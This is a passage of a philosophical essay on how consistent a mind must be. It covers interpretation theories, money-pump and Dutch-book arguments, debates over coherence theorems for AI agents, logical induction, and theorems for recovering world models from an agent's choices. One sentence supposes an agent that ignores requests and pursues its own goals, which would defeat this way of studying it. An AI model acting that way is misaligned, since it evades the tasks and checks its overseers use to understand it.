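Dennett thinks the patterns in what people do are really there, not just in the eye of the observer, but that an observer has to think in terms of beliefs and desires to see them. *True Believers* contrasts the view that having a belief is like having a virus, an objective matter inside the person, with the view that it is like having style or talent, which depends partly on what the person judging is interested in. Dennett's own account borrows from both. In a passage reproduced in Lancaster University's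 *The intentional stance*, he compares someone who predicts people from their beliefs and desires with a Martian who does not use these ideas and would find the success of such predictions marvellous and inexplicable.

### How much inconsistency a mind can survive

These philosophers all accepted that people are sometimes irrational. Davidson's interpreter leaves room for error, and *Minimal Rationality* (Cherniak, 1981) quotes Davidson as requiring only "a large degree of rationality and consistency". Still, Davidson doubted whether anything could convince us that a man preferred *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a* at once, because he thought preferences make sense only against a background of coherent attitudes. Cherniak replies that people often speak and act in ways that such inconsistent preferences explain best.

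Dennett resisted setting the required level of rationality anywhere below perfection. He compared allowing some irrationality to adding a chess rule that counts a game as legal if it has no more than *k* illegal moves. He sometimes went further, writing that a person who believes a contradiction cannot be coherently described in terms of beliefs and desires. Elsewhere he allowed that people use what they know about human failings to correct predictions based on rationality.

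The way people ordinarily explain mistakes counts against the strict version of this view. Stephen Stich imagines a boy at a lemonade stand who gives him two cents too little in change for a quarter. Stich assumes that the boy is bad at sums, not that he is a thief or believes a quarter is worth 23 cents.

*Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (Stich 1985) also cites an experiment by the psychologists Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird. They showed people four cards with half of each covered, and asked which covered halves they needed to see to check the rule that a card with a circle on the left has a circle on the right. Only five of 128 university students answered correctly. Most overlooked a card with no circle on its right half, which would break the rule if its left half had one. When the experimenters uncovered a circle on the left half, many people agreed that the card broke the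 rule but still insisted that they had not needed to see it. These people came close to plainly contradicting themselves, but observers can easily say what they believed.

Cherniak proposed a standard that people with inconsistent beliefs can meet. A believer must make some of the sound inferences that seem useful to it and remove some of the inconsistencies among its beliefs, but not necessarily all of either. He argued that if a creature could hold any number of contradictions, we could predict nothing by attributing a belief to it, because it might act on the opposite belief instead. He also argued that if believers had to remove every contradiction, no human would have beliefs, and that even trying to remove them all would be irrational for a creature with limited time and more important things to do.

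He illustrates the lower limit with a woman who lives below a dam and wants to survive. She believes that the dam will break if it rains, and that it is raining. If she never draws even useful conclusions like "the dam will break", those beliefs guide nothing she does, and it is hard to see what is gained by saying she has them.

Dennett had asked what could justify setting the standard anywhere short of perfection. Cherniak answered that the standard depends on the creature's psychology. If a man is thinking both that trumpet playing angers his landlord and that he is now playing the trumpet, he should conclude that he is angering his landlord, and it counts heavily against him if he doesn't. The failure counts less if he never brings the two thoughts to mind together, and not at all if the inference is beyond him. Mathematicians long accepted the axioms of arithmetic without knowing whether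 these implied that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, and nobody concluded that the mathematicians didn't believe the axioms.

The resulting standard is vague, and Cherniak thought it should be. A warning that an antique chair is fragile can be useful without specifying exactly how much weight the chair will bear. The philosopher Kimberly Johnston has since argued in a dissertation that inconsistent beliefs are possible even if having beliefs is a matter of being interpretable. A creature stops having beliefs when attributing them to it no longer helps anyone predict what it will do, so no particular number of contradictions marks the limit. It can have many contradictory beliefs before then if few of the contradictions affect its actions. On this standard, a machine that proves theorems but contradicts itself when a user rewords a question could still have beliefs.

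### Minds that nobody could recognise

Critics also accuse Davidson of verificationism, the doctrine that a claim has no meaning unless someone could check it. Thomas Nagel objected that even if nobody could recognise a mind that was closed to interpretation, such a mind could still exist. Scholars took Egyptian hieroglyphs for writing long before anyone could read them. Davidson could answer that the hieroglyphs were translatable all along, and that scholars had other reasons to call them writing, since human beings had carved them on tombs and temples. We might have no such clues to a wholly alien mind, but that would not show that the mind did not exist.

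Davidson's better reply was that we do not know what we are supposing when we suppose that an untranslatable language exists, because we understand truth only through languages we can translate. This goes further than saying we could never detect such a language. The argument depends on how much one reads into Tarski's requirement, which is a test for theories of truth stated in a language we know. It does not obviously follow that a sentence can be true only if it has a translation into that language. The Plutonians might translate one another well. If belief requires only that *somebody* could interpret the believer, they would count as having beliefs, though humans would never find out what those beliefs were.

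Davidson's conclusion was more cautious than many readers remember. He wrote that interpreters could never have grounds for judging that other people's concepts or beliefs differ radically from their own. But he also refused to say that all speakers share one set of concepts, because if nobody can make sense of the claim that the sets differ, nobody can make sense of the claim that they are the same. This resembles the position that Conant finds in Wittgenstein, and it gives no more support than that position does to the claim that every possible mind is like ours.

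In another paper Davidson tried to show that what interpreters must assume about speakers is actually true of them. He imagined an interpreter who knows everything. To interpret us, it would have to share most of our beliefs, and since all its beliefs are true, most of ours must be true as well. Stich objects that Davidson assumes his conclusion, because an all-knowing interpreter could interpret us only if most of our beliefs were already true. If they were not, it would fail to interpret us despite knowing everything else.

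Someone who thinks that belief is nothing more than a pattern in behaviour can more easily answer the charge of verificationism, since a pattern that no possible observer could pick out is hardly a pattern. But Dennett admitted that if some "people" turned out to be puppets under remote control from Mars, it would undermine our belief that they are true believers and moral agents, even though, as Stich points out, their behaviour would be just as predictable as before. If the discovery matters, then having beliefs depends partly on internal workings, and something could have the right internal workings without anyone being able to interpret it.

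### Whether rationality is guaranteed

If interpreters have to assume that people are rational, a separate reason to believe it would help, and Dennett looked for one in evolution. He suggested that we could take the intentional stance even towards creatures on another planet if natural selection had shaped them, presumably because selection favours true beliefs and good reasoning.

Stich answers by citing experiments in which John Garcia and colleagues gave rats food or water with a distinctive flavour and then made them ill with radiation. The rats then avoided that flavour, and other laboratories found the same effect when the radiation came up to twelve hours after the meal. In the wild, most of a rat's illnesses may have nothing to do with what it last ate, so a rat that treats every suspect flavour as poison could be wrong more often than right. Natural selection could still favour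 the habit, since missing a harmless meal is much less harmful than eating a deadly one. An aversion may not be a belief, but the same trade-off could apply to beliefs.

L. Jonathan Cohen (1981) tried to guarantee human rationality in another way. According to Stich, Cohen argued that people justify a rule of good reasoning by consulting their intuitions about particular inferences and looking for the simplest set of rules that fits most of them. A psychologist describing people's underlying ability to reason, which Cohen called their competence, would start from the same intuitions and simplify them in the same way. The psychologist would therefore arrive at the same rules, so no experiment could show that human competence is irrational.

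Cohen compared people's reasoning mistakes to slips of the tongue, which do not show that a speaker's grammar is defective. The card experiment partly supports him. When people had to check whether sealed envelopes carried the right stamp, 22 of 24 chose correctly, so people seem to have the ability even if they often fail to use it.

Stich replies that grammar is a poor model for Cohen's purposes because grammars differ. French and Korean speakers have different linguistic competences, and nobody asks which is correct. If people also differ in how they reason, Cohen's method will yield several sets of rules, and he has to say which is right. Treating each person's own rules as right for that person would excuse any bad reasoning that came naturally to them, while treating the majority's rules as right would make a common fallacy valid. Stich suggests that in practice people defer to experts,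 as they do when a statistician corrects them about chance.

Lee (1987), in *Metalogic and the Psychology of Reasoning*, makes the point, in Cohen's favour, that breaking the rules of a particular logic is a sign of irrationality only if that logic captures rational inference, and logicians have revised their systems before. This is a reason to be cautious about the experiments, but it doesn't show that people cannot be irrational.

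Even if Cohen's argument succeeded, his conclusion would cover only human beings. He takes the standard of good reasoning from human intuitions, so we should expect humans to meet it. A species with different intuitions could use his method to prove its own rationality, and might judge ours deficient.

### Measuring others against ourselves

Stich agrees with Quine, Davidson and Dennett that it becomes hard to say what people believe when they contradict themselves blatantly, but he thinks this is because such people are unlike us. On his account, to say that a woman believes it is raining is to say that she is in a state similar to the one that would lead the speaker to say "it is raining" and mean it. The similarity depends partly on what she would infer. If her inferences differ too much from the speaker's, the speaker can't comfortably put her belief into words.

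This account predicts which mistakes we find intelligible. We have all got sums wrong, so we can understand the mistake made by the boy at the lemonade stand. Stich contrasts him with Otto, a factory worker who has memorised an instruction to order an evacuation if a red light flashes. The light flashes and Otto does nothing, later explaining that he remembered the instruction and saw the light, but that it never occurred to him to order the evacuation. Nobody would accept this explanation, and people would look for a hidden motive. Otto missed only one small step, but most of us cannot imagine missing it. Stich concludes that we measure others "against ourselves" and not against an ideal of rationality, so that "irrational" comes close to meaning "unlike me".

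A defender of Davidson can accept much of this. Stich notes that Davidson, too, thought interpreters and speakers must be alike, since attributing even one belief to someone means attributing a pattern of beliefs much like one's own. The defender could add that some of the likeness is no accident, because any interpreter needs a creature whose beliefs affect what it does. Cherniak's lower limit therefore survives Stich's objection. Above that limit, Stich has the better explanation, because Cherniak's way of grading mistakes depends on knowing which inferences are easy for a particular creature. With an unfamiliar creature, we may have little to go on except what is easy for us.

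If Stich is right, consistency is partly an artefact of the interpreter's method. When an islander seems to contradict himself, the linguist changes the translation until he doesn't. When a creature's contradictions are too strange for any translation to remove, she stops attributing beliefs to it. So the minds she identifies will be largely consistent, or inconsistent only in ways she recognises, even if there are other kinds. The islanders really did assent and dissent in a pattern that fitted "or", so the linguist isn't inventing the consistency, but her method would hide many exceptions if they existed.

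Whether something has beliefs would also depend on who is interpreting it. In *Reply to Egan*, Stich says that belief attributions, on his account, are vague, vary with context and are relative to the observer. Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, had already called the dispute over animals moot, on the ground that it concerns whether our concept of belief applies to them, not what they are like. The same would apply to a dispute over an AI system. Suppose a creature contradicted itself no more often than people do, but in ways that no human ever has. Human interpreters might decide that it had no beliefs, while interpreters who made the same mistakes could easily say what it thought.

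## The view that success forces consistency

Arguments about what thought or interpretation requires depend on what counts as a thinker. Economists, decision theorists and AI researchers have another argument for consistency, which says only that inconsistent agents keep losing things they want. They conclude that any agent that is good enough at getting what it wants will be consistent. The argument mainly concerns the coherence of preferences and degrees of belief.

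### How incoherence costs money

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, as the diner did with soup, salad and pie, and will pay 1 to swap any option for one it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers C for A plus 1, and the agent accepts because it prefers C to A. For the same reason, it accepts B for C plus 1, then A for B plus 1. It now has A again and is 3 poorer, and the trader can start over. Philosophers call this a money pump.

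A Dutch book does the same to degrees of belief. Suppose a woman believes to degree 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and to degree 0.6 that it won't. If she values bets accordingly, she will pay 60 for a ticket that returns 100 if it rains and 60 for a ticket that returns 100 if it doesn't. She spends 120, but exactly one ticket will pay out, so she loses 20 whatever the weather. If both degrees of belief were 0.4, a bookmaker could buy the same two tickets from her for 80 and collect 100. She is safe from both schemes only if the two numbers add up to 1. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s used arguments of this kind to defend the rules of probability.

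Unstable answers are costly for the same reason. If a machine values a bet on a mathematical conjecture at 90 under one wording and 60 under an equivalent one, a trader can buy the bet from it at 60, sell it back at 90 and keep the difference, without knowing whether the conjecture is true.

### What the arguments assume

These losses depend on a trader who notices the incoherence and can offer the right bets. A machine that only publishes computer-checked proofs loses nothing if its answers to other questions conflict. Defenders reply that the trader only illustrates a general problem, because a traveller with cyclic preferences about three cities will waste fares circling between them even if nobody is trying to cheat her. But this reply covers only incoherence that leads to losses in the agent's actual environment, and in some models of foraging natural selection even favours incoherent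 choices.

The simple money pump also assumes that the agent cannot foresee later offers. Suppose it knows all three offers in advance, and knows that the trader will leave if it refuses one. It can infer that once it has B, it will pay to return to A. So when it has C and the trader offers B, it is choosing between keeping C and ending up with A. It prefers C, so it refuses. It has paid 1 for something it prefers to what it had, as in an ordinary purchase. Philosophers have designed longer schemes that extract money from some agents with foresight.

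An agent might instead make a plan and stick to it, such as never paying to get back something it has given up. It would then refuse the third offer even though it prefers A to B. A defender can answer that such an agent now acts coherently, since its plan stops it from acting on the whole cycle. That seems right, but it weakens the conclusion, because the agent needs only a sensible policy for dealing with its preferences and doesn't have to make the preferences themselves consistent.

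### Agents with gaps in their preferences

AI safety researchers have often written that, according to certain theorems, an agent must act as if it were maximising expected utility or risk choosing strategies worse than others available to it. Maximising expected utility means giving every outcome a number for how good it is, weighting these numbers by probability and choosing the action with the highest total. Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* argues that no such theorem exists. The forum LessWrong's index of posts on the subject, *Coherence Arguments*, includes both Thornley's essay and one with the opposite message, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*.

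In the best-known theorem offered for this view, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain conditions can be represented as maximising expected utility. They did not prove that an agent that violates the conditions will lose anything. That conclusion requires a separate money-pump argument for each condition, and Thornley thinks the argument for completeness fails.

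Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Many people's preferences have gaps. A musician with a medical degree might have no preference between a job in an orchestra and a job in a hospital. If she were indifferent, a slightly higher salary at the hospital would make her prefer that job. If she still has no preference after the raise, her preferences have a gap.

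This seems to make her vulnerable. Suppose she has the hospital post at the higher salary and swaps it for the orchestra post, since she doesn't prefer either. She then swaps the orchestra post for the hospital post at the lower salary, since she has no preference there either. She ends up with something worse than what she started with. Thornley proposes that she never choose an option that is worse, by her own preferences, than one she turned down earlier. Under this rule she refuses the second swap. Unlike the agent that sticks to its plan and turns down A, she never has to act against a preference, because she has none between the two posts.

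Some defenders say that critics have picked the wrong theorem, and point instead to Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. Roughly, if no alternative to a strategy does at least as well in every situation and better in some, then a reasoner who used probabilities could have chosen that strategy, or one very close to it. This supports coherent degrees of belief, but Wald assumes that the agent can put a number on every loss, which already rules out gaps in its preferences.

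John Wentworth and David Lorell offer two other defences. The first compares an agent with gaps in its preferences to a committee whose members each have a veto. If the members don't know which choices will come up, they may all expect to do better by agreeing in advance to give way to one another, and such agreements fill the gaps. This gives some agents a reason to complete their preferences, but a weaker one than the original threat of certain loss, because an agent that follows Thornley's rule only misses possible gains. The second defence, in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, concerns an agent that cares only about the state of the world at some final time. Wentworth and Lorell prove that some ways of behaving cannot be best for any such agent unless it values all final states equally. One example is always staying in the current state, whichever it is, when the agent could move to any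 other.

The restriction to final states is essential. Rohin Shah, in another post in the index, argues that any behaviour maximises some utility function if the function can depend on the whole history of what the agent does. The agent that paid 3 to go in a circle did very well if it likes going in circles. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) similarly suggests that theorems that represent agents as having beliefs and utilities may assign both to an agent that acts entirely at random. So an observer who calls a behaviour incoherent has already decided what the agent can reasonably care about, and may have based that decision on what humans care about.

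In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2023) examines how the argument applies to advanced AI. He concludes that it fails, but that working out why helps in modelling such systems. In *Summary*, a digest of the paper, Harris breaks the argument into three claims: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that people can predict the behaviour of agents that maximise expected utility. The first is an empirical prediction, which is plausible for exploitation that is common and causes large losses but less so for schemes that nobody will attempt. The musician is a counterexample to the second, and Shah's observation undermines the third. AI systems may still become more coherent as they improve, and researchers have begun to measure whether their preferences do.

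An agent that acts on cyclic preferences without foresight or a plan gives up things it wants, whereas an agent with gaps in its preferences can protect itself by following one simple rule. Success therefore puts some pressure on agents to be coherent, but it does not require them to rank every option against every other.

### A reasoner that is never coherent

Coherent degrees of belief must also meet a demand that no finite reasoner can satisfy. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) illustrates this with the 87,653rd digit of π. Suppose the digit is a 7. In standard logic a mathematical truth follows from anything, so this one follows from 1 + 1 = 2. The rules of probability forbid being less sure of a statement than of something that implies it, so a coherent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, before calculating anything. A student who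 gives the digit a 10% chance of being a 7 is being sensible, but a bookmaker who has done the calculation can win money from her.

Garrabrant and colleagues, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replaced the all-knowing bookmaker with one of limited ability. Their reasoner expresses its degrees of belief as prices, and each day it sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence in a mathematical language. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents means 75% confidence. A slow but reliable process publishes theorems as it proves them.

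The traders are computer programs that use the prices so far to choose what to buy and sell. A trader's running time on day *n* may grow no faster than some fixed power of *n*. A trader exploits the reasoner if, given the published theorems, its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit.

Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents for ever, and a trader buys one share every day. Once the sentence is proved, each new share brings a profit of 50 cents, and the trader has risked only what it spent before then. A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. If "A or B" is provable but neither A nor B is, the trader can buy ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents. These shares cost $5 in total and must together be worth at least $10.

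A reasoner that no such trader can exploit is a logical inductor, and Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can be one. The program sets each day's prices so that the traders it is considering have almost nothing to gain. This requires traders to adjust their orders gradually as prices change. Otherwise, they could exploit any price for a sentence meaning "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents". Below 50 cents the sentence is true, so traders should buy, and at 50 cents or above it is false, so they should sell. A trader who shifts gradually from buying to selling as the price rises does neither at some price in between.

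The program's beliefs are incoherent on every day. Each day it gives a price above zero to only finitely many sentences. The rules of probability require a price of $1 for each of the infinitely many logical truths, so it always prices some obvious truths at $0. Its beliefs become coherent only in the limit, as the number of days goes to infinity. Each price must settle down, because if it kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The price of a proven theorem must settle at $1, because a trader could keep buying it at a profit if it settled any lower.

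Logical inductors also learn patterns before they can prove them. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results to start trusting new ones. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes longer and longer to run. A logical inductor will learn to predict that each output will be 0, 1 or 2, long before it could run the program to check.

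This suggests a weaker requirement for finite reasoners. They may hold incoherent beliefs at any given time, but they should not keep a pattern of incoherence that someone with modest computing power could find and exploit for unlimited profit. In practice, this means correcting mistakes as they become easy to detect. This requirement resembles Cherniak's demand that a believer remove some of its inconsistencies, but it specifies which ones. A machine whose answers change with the wording of a question could meet the requirement if it eventually learned to recognise equivalent wordings.

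The requirement applies only to the long run. Changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor, so no finite record of absurd answers could prove that a reasoner is not one. A trader may also make a large profit, as long as the profit has a limit. Garrabrant and colleagues call their program impractical because it is extremely slow and cannot direct its effort to the questions that matter. Their theorem shows that a reasoner can be safe from a large class of exploiters without ever being coherent. In the short run, the losses a reasoner suffers from incoherence depend on who is trading with it and for how much.

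### Reading a model of the world from an agent's choices

By a parallel argument, success makes a mind at least partly knowable, because an agent that copes with many tasks must carry information about its surroundings that an observer can extract. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) traces the idea to a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant (not the philosopher of logical aliens) and Ross Ashby, whose slogan is that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, the best regulator responds to each state in a fixed way, and that this response could be the same for every state.

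Richens and colleagues' own theorem is about what they call a world model. Researchers use this term for many different things, a problem noted in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026). In the theorem, it means a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state of the environment to another. The environment must have finitely many states, and these probabilities must not change over time. The agent must be able to see which state the environment is in, choose between at least two actions and get from any state to any other. It receives a goal and always acts the same way given the same goal and history.

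A goal can be a sequence of steps, or a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of operations or find an engineer. The number of steps in the longest sequence is the goal's depth, *n*. The agent need not be perfect. For every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. Richens and colleagues don't assume that it has coherent preferences or reasons well. If the true probability of some transition is P, an observer can use the agent's choices to calculate an estimate P̂ that satisfies

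|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with a probability of one half and an agent with a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most about 7.5 percentage points at depth 101 and about 0.75 points at depth 10,001. The estimate improves as the agent handles longer goals or fails less often. Even an agent that fails most of its goals must encode an accurate model if its failure rate holds for long enough goals.

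A robot with a sticky door that opens on 30% of pushes shows how the recovery works. An observer gives the robot a goal with two alternatives. It can turn left first and then push the door ten times, succeeding if the door opens at most twice. Or it can turn right first and then push ten times, succeeding if the door opens more than twice. The second alternative has a 62% chance of success, so a competent robot turns right. The observer then changes "twice" to "three times" in both alternatives. Now the first has a 65% chance, and the robot turns left. The switch shows that the robot's choices fit a door that opens about three times in ten. With a hundred pushes, the observer could locate the switching point more precisely. A competent but imperfect robot can choose wrongly only when the two chances are close, so the observer can still find its switching point, though less exactly.

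This is also a better argument for consistency than the money pump, because it involves no trader. Suppose the robot chose "at most three times" in one test and "more than five times" in another. No single estimate of the door could justify both choices, and the second would succeed less than 5% of the time. A robot that does well on all these goals must make choices that nearly fit one estimate of the door. The argument does not extend to what the robot says about the door, or to beliefs that do not affect its success.

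Richens and colleagues tested the method in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee did not apply, but the recovered models were still accurate on average and improved with the depth of the goals the agents could handle. They also proved that the result fails for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Such an agent needs only to identify the action most likely to work, so its choices don't reveal how likely that action is to work. A creature that acted only on very good reflexes could therefore succeed at immediate goals without encoding a model of this kind.

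Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided their failure rate is below one half, and to agents that cannot see everything. Cifuentes found the second extension odd because it applies even if every state looks the same to the agent, which can then achieve a goal without knowing it has done so. The best strategy is then to choose the first move correctly and wander at random afterwards, so the whole "world model" lies in the choice of first move. If the goals concern only what the agent can observe, the agent need not know the hidden world at all.

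### What the recovered model leaves out

The method uses an agent's choices to recover facts about its environment. Richens and colleagues say that it doesn't establish whether the agent uses a model to plan, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense. It also reveals nothing about the agent's aims, since the observer supplies the goals. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* points out that theorems of this kind depend on giving the agent a known task and seeing how its behaviour changes with the task. An agent that ignored requests and pursued its own goals would not provide this evidence.

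The observer also has to know the possible states and actions beforehand. If the agent sorts the world using concepts no human could grasp, the method will describe its behaviour in the observer's terms and leave those concepts out. The theorem does not imply that the agent has access to its own model, either. An outsider extracts the model by running many tests, and the robot might be unable to say how often the door opens.

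An interpreter usually wants to know what the agent believes, including its false beliefs. Richens and colleagues show that the same method can recover these beliefs if the observer assumes that the agent's choices are nearly the best according to its own model of the world. This assumption is weaker than those of older theorems, since the agent need not rank every option. But it is still a form of the principle of charity, because the observer can infer the agent's beliefs only by assuming that it acts consistently on them.

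Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, explain why the assumption of competence matters. They prove that an imperfect agent whose choices depend only on its goal and the current state cannot keep its failure rate under any fixed limit below 100% for goals of every depth. This is compatible with the earlier theorem, which sets a maximum depth, but it means no such agent can be reliable everywhere. Lu and colleagues therefore look for the transitions on which an agent is reliable, and prove a tighter limit on the error there. At depth 100, their limit for one set of conditions is 0.67%, compared with 5.31% under the earlier theorem.

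In one test, an agent had to navigate a maze using an incomplete model. It reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both were in places that had passed the check, but often got stuck in loops when it had to fetch a pen and write on paper in places that had failed it. The check requires an independent source for the true probabilities, such as a simulator, so it is least useful where the agent knows more about its environment than the observer does.

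Without such a check, an observer can easily misread an agent's behaviour. Lu and colleagues proved that for any agent that does badly on a set of goals, there is a false model of the world in which the same behaviour counts as good. A charitable interpreter who saw the agent going in circles near the pen could conclude that it was acting sensibly on mistaken beliefs about the maze. But an accurate model combined with bad planning would explain its choices just as well.

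## The view that finite minds cannot and need not be consistent

Frege, Davidson and the defenders of money-pump arguments all treated inconsistency as a failing, though they disagreed about how much of it a mind could tolerate. Minsky thought people who want to build an intelligent machine should stop trying to prevent it. In *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* (1974), he wrote that consistency is not "necessary or even desirable" in an intelligent system that is still developing. He pointed out that people are "demonstrably inconsistent" and argued that what matters is how a thinker handles conflicts, learns from mistakes and avoids conclusions it has reason to suspect.

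Minsky was criticizing attempts to build common sense out of logic. Researchers gave a program statements, such as "the car is in the garage", and general rules for drawing conclusions, and the program tried to prove that some series of actions would get its user to the airport. Minsky objected that adding a statement to such a system can only add conclusions, so nobody can use a new statement to teach the program that a conclusion is not worth drawing. For example, it seems right that if A is near B and B is near C, then A is near C. But a program that applies this rule often enough will conclude that everything is near everything else. People use the rule once or twice and then stop. Minsky tells of a famous mathematician who was warned that one more step in his proof would lead to a paradox. He replied, "Ah, but I shall not take that step."

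In *Must Machines Be Logical?*, a chapter of his later book *The Society of Mind*, Minsky wrote that people use logic mostly to test, tidy and explain ideas that they have found in other ways. He also argued that a machine made of logical parts need not think logically. A computer with faultless circuits can store two sentences that contradict each other, and a machine can follow exact rules and still play chess badly. Edgar Allan Poe overlooked this when he argued that a chess-playing machine must be a fraud because it sometimes lost.

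The example of nearness does not show that inconsistency is desirable, because someone who applies the rule only a few times may have a vague rule and no contradictory beliefs. Logicians have since designed systems in which a new fact can cancel an old conclusion, so Minsky's complaint no longer applies to logic in general. Two better arguments for his view are that no finite mind could check all its beliefs against one another, and that a sensible thinker would sometimes keep beliefs it knows to be inconsistent.

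### Why no finite mind can check all its beliefs

A thinker is logically omniscient if it believes everything that follows from its beliefs. Parikh (2007) points out in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?* that if people were like this, anyone who knew the usual axioms of arithmetic would know every theorem that follows from them, which is absurd. A thinker who wanted to be certain that its beliefs were consistent would need much the same ability, because a contradiction may lie many steps away from the beliefs that produce it.

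Cherniak (1988), in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, calculated how hard this would be. The simplest test of consistency is a truth table, which has one line for every way in which the basic statements could be true or false. A set of beliefs is consistent if all of them are true on at least one line. Two independent statements need four lines, three need eight, and each further statement doubles the number. Cherniak imagined a computer that checks a line in the time light takes to cross a proton, or about 2.9 × 10²³ lines a second. He let it run for 20 billion years, which is longer than the universe has existed:

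2 × 10¹⁰ years × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds per year × 2.9 × 10²³ lines per second ≈ 1.8 × 10⁴¹ lines

The table for 138 independent statements has 2¹³⁸ lines, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹, so the computer would get little more than halfway through it in Cherniak's 20 billion years. It could just finish a table for 137. Using the current estimate of the universe's age, 13.8 billion years, lowers that limit by only one statement. Cherniak estimates that a human mind contains roughly three million items, including words, memories and skills.

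Beliefs that use "all" and "some" are even harder to check for consistency. The logician Alonzo Church proved in the 1930s that no procedure can determine in every case whether one such statement follows from others. Cherniak aimed these points partly at Quine and Davidson. An interpreter who assumes that a speaker is perfectly consistent credits her with a check that nothing in the universe could carry out.

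Truth tables are slow, however, and computers now use much better methods, which often find a contradiction among thousands of statements quickly. But no method is known to be quick in every case, and none exists if P and NP are different. P is roughly the class of problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP the class whose solutions it can check quickly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes the conjecture that they differ as perhaps the most fundamental in theoretical computer science.

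If people do not believe everything that follows from their beliefs, it is hard to say which consequences they do believe. Kaplan and Schubert (2000) complain that many theories without omniscience are too weak. Someone who believes that Fido is a terrier and that terriers are dogs clearly believes that Fido is a dog, but these theories cannot predict it. Simon Evnine, in *The Universality of Logic*, argues against Cherniak that every rational creature must have certain logical abilities, whatever else it finds too difficult.

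The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) looks instead at how long a thinker would need to work out an answer. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, he borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Many people can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591, since it equals 40² − 3², but few can quickly find the prime factors of 1591, even though that answer contains the same information. Aaronson suggests that knowing something often means having a method for answering a whole family of questions in a reasonable time, as when someone knows Spanish. Schoolchildren learn a quick way to multiply numbers of any length, but the published methods for factoring long numbers on ordinary computers are extremely slow. A person can therefore know how to multiply but not how to factor, and might guess that 1591 is prime a minute before correctly multiplying 43 by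 37.

This kind of knowledge does not make a thinker omniscient, even one who has all its consequences. In 1965 Alan Cobham listed some operations that are quick to carry out, such as addition and multiplication, and rules for combining them. Everything built from the list with these rules is also quick, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input, but many problems cannot be solved this way.

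Aaronson does not think this fully explains what finite thinkers know. People find it hard to tell whether large numbers are prime, but easy when the numbers end in 0. The number 432,150 belongs to both groups, so whether somebody knows if it is prime depends on whether she notices the zero. A theory about how solving time grows with problem size also does not apply to ordinary chess, because the board has a fixed size. Perfect play would take a fixed number of steps, perhaps 10⁶⁰, but nobody has enough time for them.

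None of this proves that a finite mind has to be inconsistent. On the ordinary view, true statements never contradict one another, so a mind that believed only truths would be consistent without checking for contradictions. But it could never risk a guess. Minds that guess will have some false beliefs, and these may conflict with one another or with the true ones.

### When it is reasonable to be inconsistent

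Suppose a historian publishes a book containing 300 independent claims. She has checked them carefully and is 99% sure of each. In the preface she writes that the book no doubt contains a mistake. The chance that all 300 claims are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, so she should be about 95% sure that at least one is false. But then she believes 301 things that cannot all be true. The philosopher David Makinson described this problem in 1965, and it is known as the preface paradox.

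She has no good way to become consistent. If she withdrew the whole book, she would give up about 297 truths to avoid about three errors. If she withdrew the remark in the preface, she would be claiming that the book has no errors, which is almost certainly false. She could drop a single claim, but it would probably be a true one, and she would still expect a mistake among the other 299.

The historian notices the clash and reasonably gives up nothing, which counts against the idea that a thinker must be disposed to give something up on noticing a clash. Her situation differs from that of someone who believes a meeting is on Tuesday and also that it isn't. Any 300 of her 301 beliefs could be true together, so she can learn almost nothing from the clash about which belief is mistaken.

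Perlis, in *On the Consistency of Commonsense Reasoning*, proved a similar result about default reasoning, in which a thinker draws a conclusion because it knows of nothing against it. Most people who hear that Tweety is a bird conclude that Tweety can fly, then change their minds when they learn that Tweety is an ostrich. Perlis calls a reasoner "Socratic" if it believes that at least one of the default conclusions it still accepts is false. He calls it "recollective" if it can list its past default conclusions and knows which it still accepts. He proved that no reasoner with both properties can be consistent.

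To prove this, let B₁, B₂, ..., Bₙ be the default conclusions that the reasoner still accepts. Because it can list them and is Socratic, it believes that they are not all true. But it also believes each one. Perlis gives the example of a zookeeper who has recorded 1,000 birds as able to fly. The zookeeper may believe every entry and still grant that some are wrong.

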